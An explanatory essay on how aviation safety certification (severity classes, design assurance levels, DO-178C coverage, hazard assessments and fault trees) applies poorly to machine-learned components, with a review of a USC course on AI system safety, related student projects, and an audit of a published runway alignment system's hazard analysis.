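# Applying aviation safety engineering to AI systems

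## How aircraft systems are shown to be safe, and why learned software does not fit

Aviation safety engineering is the set of procedures aircraft manufacturers use to look for what can go wrong with an aircraft, design against it, and show a public authority that they have done enough. Engineers developed these procedures for mechanical and electrical equipment and later extended them to software that people write line by line. Manufacturers now also want to use machine-learning systems in aircraft, and the behaviour of these systems comes from examples rather than line-by-line programming.

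A neural network can help keep an aircraft aligned with the runway as it rolls. The network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft has drifted from the centreline, and a controller steers using that estimate. With conventional software, an inspector can ask which requirement any line of code serves, and the developer must have an answer. The network consists of a large set of numbers that nobody chose, rather than lines of code that can each be traced to a requirement. An inspector who read every number would still not know what the aircraft will do on a wet runway at dusk.

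That matters a lot for software, because much of the case for its safety in an aircraft depends on the inspector's question.

### From severity to evidence

Certification is an authority's formal finding that a design complies with the airworthiness rules. For large aeroplanes, the main authorities here are the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and both number their central rule on systems 25.1309. The rule covers failure conditions, states that affect the aircraft or its occupants and that one or more failures caused or contributed to. In the European wording, which appears among the equipment rules in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, a catastrophic failure condition must be extremely improbable and must not result from a single failure. A hazardous one must be extremely remote, and a major one remote.

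These adjectives correspond to numerical probabilities. The company seeking approval (the applicant) lists the aircraft's functions, works out how each could fail, and classifies the resulting failure conditions by severity. Severity determines how rare a failure condition must be and sets the function's design assurance level (DAL), a letter from A to E that indicates how rigorously the function must be developed. The severity classes and probabilities below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its current guidance on the rule. The DAL letters come from an industry standard, ARP4754B.

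| Severity | Typical effect | Required rarity | Average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload; possible injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
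| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | Probable | 10⁻³ or less (for reference) | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | No requirement | E |

The probabilities are order-of-magnitude figures, and for the two rarest classes the FAA may accept a result within a factor of three of them. Applicants need not do any calculations for minor failure conditions. The agency treats the figures as a supplement to engineering judgement, so meeting them helps a design gain approval but does not guarantee it.

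The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour comes from earlier European guidance, which set a target of 10⁻⁷ for all of an aeroplane's catastrophic system failures together and divided it equally among what works out to a hundred failure conditions. Nobody can check such a small number by flying. A fleet of a thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than three centuries to accumulate a billion hours. Engineers instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of components. If two components fail independently, each with a probability of 10⁻⁵ in an hour, the probability that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰. The ban on catastrophic single failures also encourages redundancy, because the FAA has designers assume that any single element may fail on any flight, however unlikely that seems.

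The sum works for parts that break at a measurable rate. Software does not wear out. A mistake in it is present in every copy from the first day, and two computers that run the same program on the same inputs will make the same mistake at the same moment. *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020) explains that the safety assessment therefore gives software no failure rate. (AFE 87 was a project of the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute, AVSI, in which Airbus, Boeing, the FAA, NASA and others examined machine learning.) The assessment treats software qualitatively, assuming that developers who work to the assigned level will have kept out any design error that could contribute to a hazard. It thus uses the DAL in place of a probability, and the claim that a level A program will not bring down the aircraft rests on how people built the program.

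Engineers can test a simple system exhaustively. With a complex one, they either cannot list all the states or have too many tests to finish, so the FAA lets the applicant use development assurance. Development assurance consists of planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation.

### What the standards ask for

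Four industry documents from two standards bodies, SAE International and RTCA, set out these actions. SAE's ARP4754B covers the development of the whole aircraft and its systems, from requirements and architecture to the assignment of DALs. SAE's ARP4761A describes the safety assessment methods for identifying failure conditions and estimating their likelihood. RTCA's DO-178C gives the objectives that software developers must meet at each DAL, and RTCA's DO-254 does the same for complex electronic hardware.

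These documents are means of compliance, not law. A means of compliance is a method that an authority accepts for showing that a design meets a rule. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) points out that an applicant may propose a different method, but the authority might not agree to it.

Developers who work to DO-178C refine the system requirements into high-level requirements for the software, and those into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. They record the links between these steps, so that each requirement can be traced to its code and each piece of code to its requirement. How much of this they must show depends on the software's level. According to Luettig and colleagues, level D may require assurance only for the high-level requirements, while the objectives for level C and above cover every layer.

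Testers write tests from the requirements and check that the program passes them. They then measure how much of the program those tests exercised, which engineers call structural coverage. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level A, they must achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means showing that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program deploys the spoilers if the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is at idle. The tests must include a pair of cases in which changing only the wheel condition changes the decision, and another pair that does the same for the throttle. If some code has not run after every requirement has been tested, a test or a requirement is missing, or the program contains code that no requirement calls for.

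That last possibility is a major reason for measuring coverage. Redman and colleagues describe the structure as the foundation for claiming both that the software does what its requirements specify and that it does nothing else.

### Training, weights and inference

A neural network is a long calculation, arranged in layers of nodes. Each node takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products (often with a constant, the bias) and passes the sum through a simple activation function:

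$$y = f(w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + \dots + w_n a_n + b)$$

Here the *a*'s are the inputs, the *w*'s are the weights and *b* is the bias. A common choice for *f* is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive sum unchanged. With inputs of 2 and 1, weights of 0.5 and −3 and no bias, the sum is −2 and the node outputs 0. If the second weight were 1 instead, the node would output 2. In the runway case, the first layer takes in the pixel values and the last layer outputs the offset from the centreline.

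Developers set the network's weights by training it rather than by hand. They run the network on many images for which they already know the right offset, measure the error with a loss function, and use an algorithm called gradient descent to adjust each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this over the whole set of images many times. Then they test the network on images kept out of training, freeze the weights, and install the trained model on the aircraft. Running the trained model on new images is called inference. Redman and colleagues concluded that the first uses in commercial aviation would all involve frozen models, which do not learn in flight. In principle, a frozen model gives the same answer every time it is run on the same image.

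### Where the chain breaks

A year after the AVSI report, SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE jointly issued *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a "statement of concerns". It reviews whether existing standards are compatible with machine learning and outlines what a new standard would need. A joint SAE and EUROCAE committee took on the task of developing one. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer trace five concerns to these two reports, along with the conclusion that conventional development assurance is not enough on its own.

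The first difficulty is with requirements. An engineer can write "Estimate the offset from the centreline to within one metre" before any training. But nobody can write the low-level requirements beneath it, which would have to state what patterns of pixels count as a centreline when tyre rubber covers half the paint. The training images contain that information implicitly. Redman and colleagues do not accept the training set as a substitute for a specification, because it may be incomplete and nothing guarantees that it represents the inputs the system will receive. Luettig and colleagues do treat the data as low-level requirements, but they still find a gap between what the requirements specify and what the network does.

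Without low-level requirements, the weights cannot be traced to anything. An engineer can extract all of them, but they do not describe any intended behaviour. According to *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), neither the weights nor the individual lines of code represent design choices that trace back to a specific requirement. Most of the program is a loop of multiplications and additions, which could be the same whether the network finds runways or sorts parcels.

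Full structural coverage is easy to reach on a neural network, but it is much weaker evidence than it is for ordinary software. Every node takes part in processing a single image, so one test case can reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note. An ordinary program keeps many of its behaviours in separate parts of the code, so a line that no test runs may point to a problem, whereas a network spreads all its behaviours over the same weights. Cofer concludes that full coverage of a network does not reveal unintended behaviour, missing requirements or a shortage of data. A stricter criterion would require tests for every combination of zero and non-zero ReLU outputs, but 300 nodes allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is far too many to test. Researchers have also tried treating neurons as the counterpart of lines of code, but Luettig and colleagues report that this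 does not cover behaviour in the way that code coverage does.

All this matters more because a network can't be relied on to behave on new images as it did on the old ones. It usually does, since training is meant to make it generalise, but Redman and colleagues warn that slight changes to an input, some too small for a person to perceive, can produce a wrong output. Errors can also occur on ordinary inputs. Cofer describes an analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network that found a fault no one would have spotted by reading the code. The network always turned the aircraft away from a dangerously close one flying in the same direction, but did not turn it away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance.

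The remaining concern is that the model on the aircraft differs slightly from the one the developers trained. They train it on powerful computers on the ground, with tools that may be unsuitable for safety-critical equipment, but it runs on a small computer on board. Moving it can involve a new programming language, or pruning, which removes the weights and nodes that contribute least (Redman and colleagues mention cuts of more than 90% with minimal effect on performance). Any such conversion can alter the outputs. This looks the most tractable of the five concerns, because engineers can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results. The specialised chips that speed up large networks are harder to deal with. Luettig and colleagues list obstacles that include the chips' non-deterministic features and vendors' reluctance to disclose the internal design.

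Aviation already uses statistical evidence, so the statistical nature of neural networks cannot fully explain why they don't fit its safety methods. According to Luettig and colleagues, the rules for landing in poor visibility let an applicant use a pass-or-fail method that requires at least 46 successful approaches, at a confidence level of 90%. At that confidence, 46 successes in a row support a success rate of only about 95%. The method is credible because engineers know what the errors depend on, such as wind, weight and the ground equipment, and vary those things in the tests. Nobody has a comparably short list of factors for a network that reads camera images.

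The error rates are also far above the targets in the table. Redman and colleagues expect a learned component to fail periodically even when its developers have done nothing wrong. A network that processes ten images a second and is right 99.9% of the time gives 36 wrong estimates an hour. A single wrong estimate is not necessarily a failure condition, because the controller can smooth it out. But these errors come in runs, because glare that spoils one estimate will probably spoil the next.

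Redundancy, the usual remedy, does not help much either. Running copies of a program on several computers protects against a computer failing, but it relies on the program itself being good enough, and Redman and colleagues doubt that this is true of learned software. Manufacturers can reduce shared mistakes in conventional software by using different languages, compilers or development methods. Luettig and colleagues consider it an open question how to make two neural networks comparably different, since the training data, network layout and starting weights could each introduce a common fault.

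Redman and colleagues call the existing standards necessary but insufficient, and the code and computer that run a network still have to meet the standards' intent. How far the standards fall short depends on the DAL. Cofer describes level D software as a "black box" that developers test against its requirements while showing very little about what is inside, so a network can meet level D much as any other program would. From level C upward, developers must also provide low-level requirements and a trace from those to the code, and a trained network has neither in the form that DO-178C expects.

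## The USC Aviation Safety and Security Program and its course on AI

The Aviation Safety and Security Program at the University of Southern California (USC) in Los Angeles teaches people who work in aviation safety. Engineers and managers who must decide whether to accept a learned component can take its short course, Artificial Intelligence System Safety (AISYS). The program does not approve aircraft, and the standards described above come from other bodies.

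The programme began in 1952 with a grant from the United States Air Force, which was losing too many aircraft and pilots and wanted USC to research the root causes. Jones (2019), in *Where Investigators Learn to Prevent Accidents*, dates the first class to 1953. At first, instructors taught mainly the causes of military accidents. They later added civil aviation and now put more emphasis on finding hazards before an accident happens.

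The USC Aviation Safety and Security Program teaches more than 1,000 students a year, in courses that last days rather than terms. Its past students include staff of the FAA, the National Transportation Safety Board (which investigates accidents in the United States) and all the major US airlines. In August 2026 the program listed 28 courses, on subjects from helicopter accidents to aviation law. It has a laboratory in an old warehouse, where students examine the wreckage of real crashes to work out what went wrong.

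Students can earn a certificate in Aviation Safety and Security or one in System Safety, the practice of finding and controlling hazards in every phase of a system's life. The USC Aviation Safety and Security Program's *System Safety Certificate* (2017, updated April 2026) requires three core courses: System Safety, Software Safety, and Human Error Analysis for System Safety. AISYS is one of three electives that can complete the certificate.

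The USC Aviation Safety and Security Program's core course, *System Safety (SSC)*, emphasizes military projects and contracts. The AISYS outline does not name DO-178C, DALs or any other part of the civil approval process, though the instructors may well discuss them. Someone who wanted to certify the runway network probably could not rely on AISYS as a guide to the paperwork.

### What the course covers

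The USC Aviation Safety and Security Program's *Artificial Intelligence System Safety (AISYS)*, last updated in August 2025, describes a four-and-a-half-day course for engineers, programme managers and senior managers responsible for developing or accepting systems that use AI. Participants should already know the concepts and processes of system safety and software safety, but they do not need a background in machine learning.

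USC scheduled a session of the course for 16–20 March 2026, priced at $3,300. The programme still listed the course in August, but no later dates seem to be public. The core System Safety course, by contrast, already has dates in December 2026 and spring 2027.

The course outline has ten parts and begins with definitions and techniques. It uses "AI" broadly, to include route optimisation, tree search, deep learning, simulation, reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards) and agents. Some of these techniques pose few of the problems described above. For example, an inspector can ask what each line of a hand-written route optimiser is for.

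The next part of the course is called "ML Explainability", though most of its topics are statistical. Students learn about sampling bias, outliers and "p-hacking", which means trying many analyses until one looks significant. They also learn to read a confusion matrix, a table that compares a model's answers with the correct ones. Suppose a network has to detect whether an aircraft is on or off the centreline, and the aircraft is off it in 20 of 1,000 test images. A network that always outputs "on" is right 98% of the time, but the matrix shows that it missed all 20 of the cases that matter. An assessor can use measures like this to see how often a model is wrong, but not why it gave a particular answer, which is what researchers usually mean by explainability.

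The part on autonomous systems covers both aircraft and ground vehicles, including how they locate themselves, detect objects and share work with people. It also compares modular and end-to-end systems. The runway system is modular because the network produces an offset and a separate controller steers. An end-to-end system would turn the camera image directly into a steering command, leaving engineers no offset estimate to check. The next part covers hiring data scientists, which may help managers who cannot judge a candidate's technical skills themselves, though it seems out of place in a safety course.

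The second half of the outline covers safety methods. Students consider where AI belongs in their organisation's existing safety work, then study hazard analysis. This includes data safety analysis; functional hazard assessment (FHA), which tabulates how each function can fail and how serious each failure would be; and analysis of the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. Later topics are assurance of the machine-learning process and the testing and "safety prompting" of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The course ends with an organisation's AI policy and its safety management system (SMS), the standing process it uses to find and reduce risks.

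USC awards 3.2 continuing education units for the course, which at the usual ten hours per unit is 32 hours, or about three hours for each part. A student could learn in that time what an FHA of a learned component involves, but probably not how to do a good one unaided, so the requirement to know system safety beforehand is important.

According to 365 Data Science's *Thomas Nield*, Nield teaches AI system safety at USC. He worked in the airline industry for a decade before writing books on data science and SQL. The USC Aviation Safety and Security Program's *Thomas Nield* (2021) also describes his work for clients on system safety approaches to AI. The programme's director, Thomas Anthony, helped develop a course on system safety for AI and machine learning, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Thomas Anthony*.

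USC does not seem to have published any measure of whether AISYS works. The programme reports numbers of students and courses, but these do not measure what people do differently afterwards. A better test would give engineers the same design before and after the course and compare the hazards they find. The teaching materials do not seem to be public either, so outsiders must rely mostly on the course outline. The outline does not suggest that USC invented the methods it lists, and one of them, FHA, was an established part of aircraft safety assessment long before the course existed.

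### "Just another tool"

One stated aim of the course is to apply existing software safety methods to AI and "establish why AI is just another tool in a suite of software functionalities". The course description does not include the argument for this claim, which could mean two different things.

It could mean that AI should go through the same hazard analysis as everything else, which seems right. An FHA of the runway system would cover the case where the estimated offset is wrong by five metres at high speed. The aircraft might leave the runway, which would be equally severe whether the estimate came from a programmer's formula or a trained network. The severity depends on things outside the network, such as the aircraft's speed, the design of the controller and how quickly the pilot can take over. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes the same point more generally, describing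 safety as an emergent property that people can control only across all the elements of a system. It also draws on decades of lessons from earlier software-based automation in aviation and other fields.

If the claim instead means that existing software methods are enough, the problems with requirements, traceability and coverage count heavily against it, as does the role of data. At a webinar covered in the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich said that organisations often collect training data as a side effect of ordinary business, with no connection to the setting in which they will use the model. For example, an airline might have thousands of hours of runway video, nearly all of it recorded by day at its home airport, because its cameras were running anyway. Requirements for conventional software can also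 be wrong, but someone has to write them down, so a reviewer can read them.

Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, takes a position between these two. He starts from the traditional steps, in which engineers define the ODD, divide it into scenarios, analyse the hazards of each one, and estimate how likely and severe each harm is. For machine learning, he has developers collect data for each scenario, so that dusk, rain and worn paint would each get their own images. He adds detection of anomalies and near misses in operation, and continual redesign. The redesign is the hardest part to reconcile with aviation, because a manufacturer cannot freely change a design that an authority has approved.

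The AISYS outline is closer to Dietterich's position than the slogan suggests. It has separate topics for data safety, machine-learning process assurance and language-model assurance, which a course would hardly need if ordinary software methods covered everything. The slogan makes more sense as advice to managers that a product containing AI still needs hazard analysis.

### "AI System Safety" and "AI Safety"

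The outline also distinguishes "AI System Safety", which it defines by loss of life or property, illness and environmental damage, from "AI Safety", which it defines by illegal, immoral or unethical outcomes.

Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond, in *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, call safety in AI "a nebulous concept" and argue that the field has to define it first, which is a good reason to draw distinctions. This distinction is useful because the two kinds of outcome need different evidence. Suppose an airline uses one model to read runway images and another to sort job applications. Engineers can put the first through an FHA and rate its failures using the severity table. The table doesn't cover unfair hiring, so the second model needs legal review and measurements of bias. The distinction also helps with a single model, since a language model might refuse every offensive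 request and still give a crew the wrong landing distance.

But some cases fit both terms, because the first refers to the harm and the second to the rule or value that someone has broken. *USC Engineers Offer Solutions to Stop Unsafe AI Behaviors* (Tang, 2026), an article from the engineering school that runs the aviation programme, lists chatbots that help people make explosives among recent safety failures. Such help may be illegal and may also kill people. A vandal who paints a false centreline to fool the runway camera breaks the law and creates a hazard.

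Other people also use "AI safety" in ways that do not match the course's definition:

- In Oregon State University's *Exploration 5.2*, a teaching unit on AI safety, the topics include alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people want, and the risks from a future system superior to humans at every mental task.
- *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* describes another course that teaches hazard analysis, but its hazards include existential ones, meaning threats to humanity's survival.
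- USC Information Sciences Institute's *Making AI Safe and Fair* notes that some people count bias and fairness as part of AI safety. This is the closest of these uses to the AISYS definition.
- Carnegie Mellon University's *Safety*, a textbook chapter, counts smaller harms too, such as noise from a faulty alarm or stress from inappropriate video recommendations.

The labels can be confusing. An AI system that killed large numbers of people would come under "AI System Safety" in the AISYS outline, since the harm is loss of life, but most people who study that risk call their subject "AI safety". The stress in the Carnegie Mellon example may not fit either of the course's categories, because it need not amount to an illness or break any rule. An engineer who uses the AISYS definitions in a meeting with AI researchers would do better to name the harm than to rely on either term.

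### The student projects

The programme does not appear to have published its own research on AI. Anthony's listed magazine articles are about human factors. *New USC Course is Data for Safety Management* (Scalese, 2016) announced a flight-data course that dealt with flight recorders and basic statistics. The programme's clearest link to research that uses AI is a student competition, the 2023 FAA Data Challenge.

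The FAA's Chief Data Office sponsored the competition, which asked university teams to apply AI and other analytics to aviation problems (Georgia Tech, *ASDL Student Selected as Finalist in FAA Data Challenge*). Two USC teams were among the ten finalists, but neither won a prize. First place and $25,000 went to a doctoral student who used social media data to estimate the risk that drones pose to people on the ground in cities (Georgia Tech, *ASDL Ph.D. Student Takes First Place in the FAA Data Challenge*, 2023).

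One USC team, made up of applied data science master's students Vivian Lin, Andrew Bruneel and Tiffany Hoi Ching Wong, studied runway incursions and excursions. Lin described an incursion as two aircraft coming too close together on a runway. In an excursion, an aircraft runs off the runway. USC Viterbi's *Too Close for Comfort* (2023) reports that the best data were confidential, so the students used the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a public collection of voluntary reports that NASA supports. They combined its incursion and excursion reports from 2000 to 2019 with flight data and weather reports.

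Much of the ASRS material is free text written by pilots and controllers. The students used clustering, which groups similar items without needing labels, to pick out key words. They concluded that communication, control of the aircraft and following airport procedures were important for avoiding these incidents. They also suggested that unstable approaches, in which an aircraft comes in too fast or descends too steeply, may contribute to them.

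These findings would not surprise a pilot, and word patterns in voluntary reports cannot establish what causes incidents. The students' more useful findings were about the data. The records did not show whether altitudes were corrected for air pressure, flights lacked unique identifiers, and reporters used no standard vocabulary. Several judges welcomed these points but worried about the students' proposed policy changes, because blame has to be handled carefully in a system that relies on people reporting themselves. The phrase "Use AI to Prevent Aircraft Collisions" in the USC article's headline greatly overstates what the students did.

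The aviation programme's role was advisory. Its administrator, Daniel Scalese, was the team's main contact. Najmedin Meshkati and the computer scientist Yolanda Gil helped the students choose their subject. Meshkati, a USC professor, has also taught in the aviation programme, according to AirlineRatings' *Dr Meshkati Honored For Work In Human Factors*.

The other team's only stated connection with the programme is a mention in its news. Roger Ghanem, a professor of civil and environmental engineering, formed and advised the team. Its four students built a machine-learning model for rescheduling flights after disruptions such as bad weather. They sampled flight paths from NASA's Sherlock database and calculated emissions with the Aviation Environmental Design Tool. They produced a workflow for rerouting flights that accounts for both safety risk and emissions. One member, Emma Silverstein,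 said the workflow appeared viable but might not be practical yet.

USC students returned to runway incursions that autumn in a separate project that Gil co-advised. CKIDS DataFirst's *Data Assessment* describes about 46,000 ASRS reports, which the students selected by searching for words such as "runway", "ramp" and "taxiway". A report can mention a runway without describing an incursion, so the set probably includes many other events. The results CKIDS DataFirst posted are frequent words and simple breakdowns, which show human factors and aircraft problems as the leading causes. The section for the model's performance is still an empty template. California, Texas and Florida had very high numbers of incursions, but they also have a lot of air traffic, and the students did not give a rate per flight.

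## Finding the hazards of a learned component

Engineers look for the hazards of a learned component by starting with the aircraft and working inwards. The network comes late in the analysis, because a wrong number inside a computer hurts nobody until something steers by it. For a learned component, the functional hazard assessment (FHA) and the steps around it run in this order:

1. State what the function does for the aircraft, without assuming how anyone will build it: "provide lateral steering", not "run the vision model".
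2. Bound the operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which the system has to work.
3. For each function and each phase of flight, write down what happens if the function is lost and what happens if it carries on with a wrong output that nobody notices.
4. Judge the effect on the aircraft, the crew and the other occupants, allowing for any warning the crew would get and anything they could do about it.
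5. Assign a severity, and from that the design assurance level (DAL).
6. Derive requirements that prevent each failure condition or limit its effect, and feed the results back into the assessment of the whole aircraft.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies most of these steps to a hypothetical runway alignment system. The team works for General Electric's aerospace and research businesses. The FAA sponsored the study, but it does not represent FAA policy. The team had already tried its methods on a DAL D example, where a failure would have minor consequences, and wanted a harder one, so it assumed DAL A from the start.

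### The runway alignment system

The AI-Assisted Autonomous Runway Alignment system takes over after touchdown and keeps the aircraft pointed down the centreline as it slows. Paul and colleagues intend it for emergencies in which the pilots are incapacitated, as on the Helios Airways flight of 2005, and as extra help for healthy pilots.

The aircraft carries three cameras, on the nose, the left wing and the right wing. Each camera unit prepares its own images, which for the published network means cropping out the sky, removing the colour and shrinking the picture to 8 by 16 pixels. It then passes them to its own perception subsystem, where an input filter rejects images unlike those in the training data. A neural network uses the rest to estimate the aircraft's lateral distance from the centreline and its heading angle relative to the centreline. The flight management system (FMS), the computer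 that guides the aircraft along its route, uses the three pairs of estimates to decide on a correction, which the autopilot carries out. One version of the design includes a person who can override the autopilot, and the other does not.

The FMS needs both the aircraft's heading error and its distance from the centreline. An aircraft rolling at 50 metres a second with its nose 2° off the centreline drifts sideways by about 1.7 metres every second, even if it is on the line now. Another aircraft might be running parallel to the centreline with its wheels near the edge of the runway.

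### Six failure conditions

The FHA worksheet has a line for each failure condition, listing its function, flight phase, effect, severity, minimum DAL, the justification for the severity, and the planned method of verification. The phases run from standing at the gate to landing. If the severity differs between phases, the engineer adds a separate line for each phase. For example, losing the steering function while parked would have no safety effect, so it would need a separate line from losing it at 100 knots.

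Paul and colleagues list six failure conditions at three levels of the system. They place all six in the landing phase and classify them as catastrophic, which corresponds to DAL A.

| Level | Failure condition | Cause or description | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Loss of lateral steering | The system no longer steers | The aircraft cannot land safely |
| Whole system | Incorrect lateral steering | The system steers wrongly | The aircraft cannot land safely |
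| Perception subsystems | Loss of lateral correction data | All three subsystems stop supplying data | The FMS may be unable to work out the alignment |
| Perception subsystems | Hazardously misleading correction | The combined output of the subsystems is wrong | The FMS may choose a wrong path |
| Network | Robustness failure | Common noise, tilt or stretching that was missing from the training data | The network gives a wrong correction |
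| Network | Out-of-distribution input | A change in the input data over time, such as a recalibrated camera | The filter rejects the image and the network gives no output |

A robustness failure produces a wrong correction, which can cause the flight management system (FMS) to steer the aircraft off the runway. An out-of-distribution image produces no correction, and if all three subsystems produce no correction, the aircraft loses its steering.

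The input filter therefore replaces a possibly wrong answer with no answer. That is usually an improvement, because a crew that knows a function is unavailable can take over. In this worksheet, a missing answer is also catastrophic, so the filter helps only if another camera still has a usable image.

The severity ratings look weaker than the rest of the table. For the two steering conditions, the table gives the same phrase, "Loss of ability for the aircraft to perform safe landing", as both the effect and the justification for the severity. A certification reviewer would want to know the aircraft's speed, the width of the runway, and whether the pilot gets a warning. A loss of steering that sets off an alarm might well deserve a lower rating with an alert pilot on board than in an aircraft with no pilot. Rating everything as catastrophic is cautious and suits a study meant to provide a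 DAL A example, but an applicant would have to justify it.

### When nothing has broken

The usual definition of a failure condition includes one or more failures among its causes. For a camera or a computer, a failure normally means that some part has stopped working as designed. A network that misreads a clear image of a runway has not failed in this sense. Its weights haven't changed since the developers froze them, the computer did the arithmetic correctly, and nobody expected the network to be right every time.

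Paul and colleagues accept such a mistake as "acceptable" behaviour for a trained model but still count it as a failure condition if it can contribute to a higher-level one. They classify failure conditions by their consequences, whatever the cause. In their example, the network on the right wing gives a wrong output for an ordinary image it has not seen before. The subsystem has no information about runways beyond its training data, so it cannot detect the error. The wrong output goes to the FMS, which may use it to steer.

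An engineer has to ask what happens if a learned component works but its output is wrong. Spare parts and self-tests protect against breakdowns but would not catch this kind of mistake. The engineer therefore has to examine the components that receive the output, since only they have other information to compare it with.

The worksheet has no line for the simplest case, a clear daytime image that the network gets wrong. The robustness line is about distortions missing from the training data, and the out-of-distribution line is about inputs that have changed, so this error doesn't fit well under either. Paul and colleagues' general definition does cover it, but a separate line would be useful because the remedies differ. Developers can treat a known distortion by adding distorted images to the training data, but they can't do that for an error they don't know about.

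### Where the network sits in a fault tree

Once engineers have identified a catastrophic failure condition, they need to show that it is improbable enough, often with a fault tree. This is a diagram with the unwanted event at the top and its causes underneath. Any one of the causes joined by an OR gate can produce the event, so engineers add their probabilities (a good approximation when they are small). Causes joined by an AND gate produce the event only if they all occur, so engineers multiply their probabilities if the causes are independent.

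Paul and colleagues' design implies most of a fault tree, though they do not draw one. The top event is "incorrect lateral steering". Below it, an OR gate joins three causes: the autopilot carries out a good command wrongly, the FMS works out a bad command from good data, or the perception subsystems supply misleading data. If the FMS can outvote one bad subsystem, the last cause needs at least two subsystems to be wrong together. Below each subsystem, another OR gate joins a camera fault, a computer fault, and the network misreading an image that the filter has let through. The network is therefore at the bottom of the tree, next to hardware that has a measured failure rate.

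If each subsystem gave misleading data with probability *p* in an hour, independently of the others, the chance that two or more did so in the same hour would be about

$$3p^2$$

With *p* at 10⁻⁵ this is 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the limit of 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic failure condition. But the result depends heavily on the errors being independent. If one in a hundred of these errors also affected a second subsystem, the shared errors would contribute roughly 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the limit. One in a hundred seems optimistic, because three cameras on one aircraft view the same wet runway under the same low sun.

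Nobody has a value of *p* for the network in any case. Engineers can reuse a camera's measured failure rate because a camera breaks down about as often whatever it is pointing at, but a frozen network's error rate depends on the images it receives. The published runway network, for instance, has much larger errors at night than by day, so its error rate would change if an airline moved its flights to the evening.

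Developers' existing performance measures are hard to convert into failure probabilities. The runway network's developers scored it by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between its outputs and the right answers, added up over distance and heading. One network might always be 1 metre out, while another is perfect on 99 images in 100 and 10 metres out on the last. Both have a mean squared error of 1 for distance, but only the second makes an error that could send an aircraft onto the grass. In the NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) observe that performance metrics do not readily relate to safety objectives. Paul and colleagues list as an open question how to assign failure probabilities to models, as engineers do for sensors.

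An analyst could assign the network no failure probability and rely on the DAL, as with other software, but a trained network lacks the low-level requirements and traceability that approach depends on. A stricter option is to assume that the network will be wrong and check whether the other systems can keep the aircraft safe. This avoids inventing a probability, but if the analyst assumes that all three networks are wrong at once, the present design has no other source of steering guidance.

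### Auditing the requirements

Paul and colleagues publish four requirements for the system. In shortened form:

- **System level:** The perception subsystem shall compute the angle between the aircraft's centreline and the runway's during approach and landing.
- **High level:** The network shall compute the same angle, in the same phases, when it receives a filtered image.
- **Low level:** The training data shall include altered images that exercise all known non-adversarial variations that can affect the output in the foreseeable operating conditions.
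- **FMS:** The FMS shall announce a failure when the three inputs disagree for ten cycles in a row.

The requirements omit the lateral distance, although the design has the network compute it and the FMS needs it. A network that gave a perfect heading and no distance would meet every requirement in the list, and so would an aircraft running parallel to the centreline with its wheels near the edge.

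The requirements for the heading are also incomplete. They include no tolerance, so a tester cannot tell whether an answer 3° off passes. They include no time limit, even though an aircraft rolling at 50 metres a second covers 25 metres in half a second. They also apply during approach, which ends before touchdown, but the system is meant to start working after touchdown, and the hazard table covers only landing.

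A reviewer does not need to know much about neural networks to find these gaps. Agogino and colleagues expect engineers to check the requirements for a learned component as they would any others, for completeness, consistency, validity and traceability to the level above. They also expect those requirements to include performance, tolerances, the ODD and the data needed for training. Much of this comes down to laying two lists side by side:

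| Check | Result for the runway system |
|---|---|
| Does every output in the design have a requirement? | Lateral distance has none |
| Does every component have requirements and failure conditions? | The input filter has no requirement, and no failure condition covers a filter that lets a bad image through |
| Do the hazard table and the requirements cover the same phases? | Approach appears only in the requirements |
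| Does some requirement deal with each failure condition? | None clearly covers the loss of data from all three subsystems |
| Could a test show that the requirement has not been met? | The heading has no tolerance, and nobody has listed the "known" variations |
| Do the references and labels agree? | The filter and the network share one identifier, and the instructions for assigning the DAL refer to a section that does not exist |

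The shared identifier may be only a typing error, but it is in the part of the document meant for software tools. A tool that traced requirements to components could record work done on the network as work done on the filter. The severity definitions also need checking, because Paul and colleagues cite guidance for large aeroplanes in the main text and a circular for small ones in the appendix.

Paul and colleagues state that their list of failure conditions is not exhaustive, and they put the quality of the training-data requirement outside their scope. They mainly wanted to build a safety argument on these examples, so it would be unfair to judge the study as an application for approval. But an engineer who copied the requirements into a real project would also copy these gaps.

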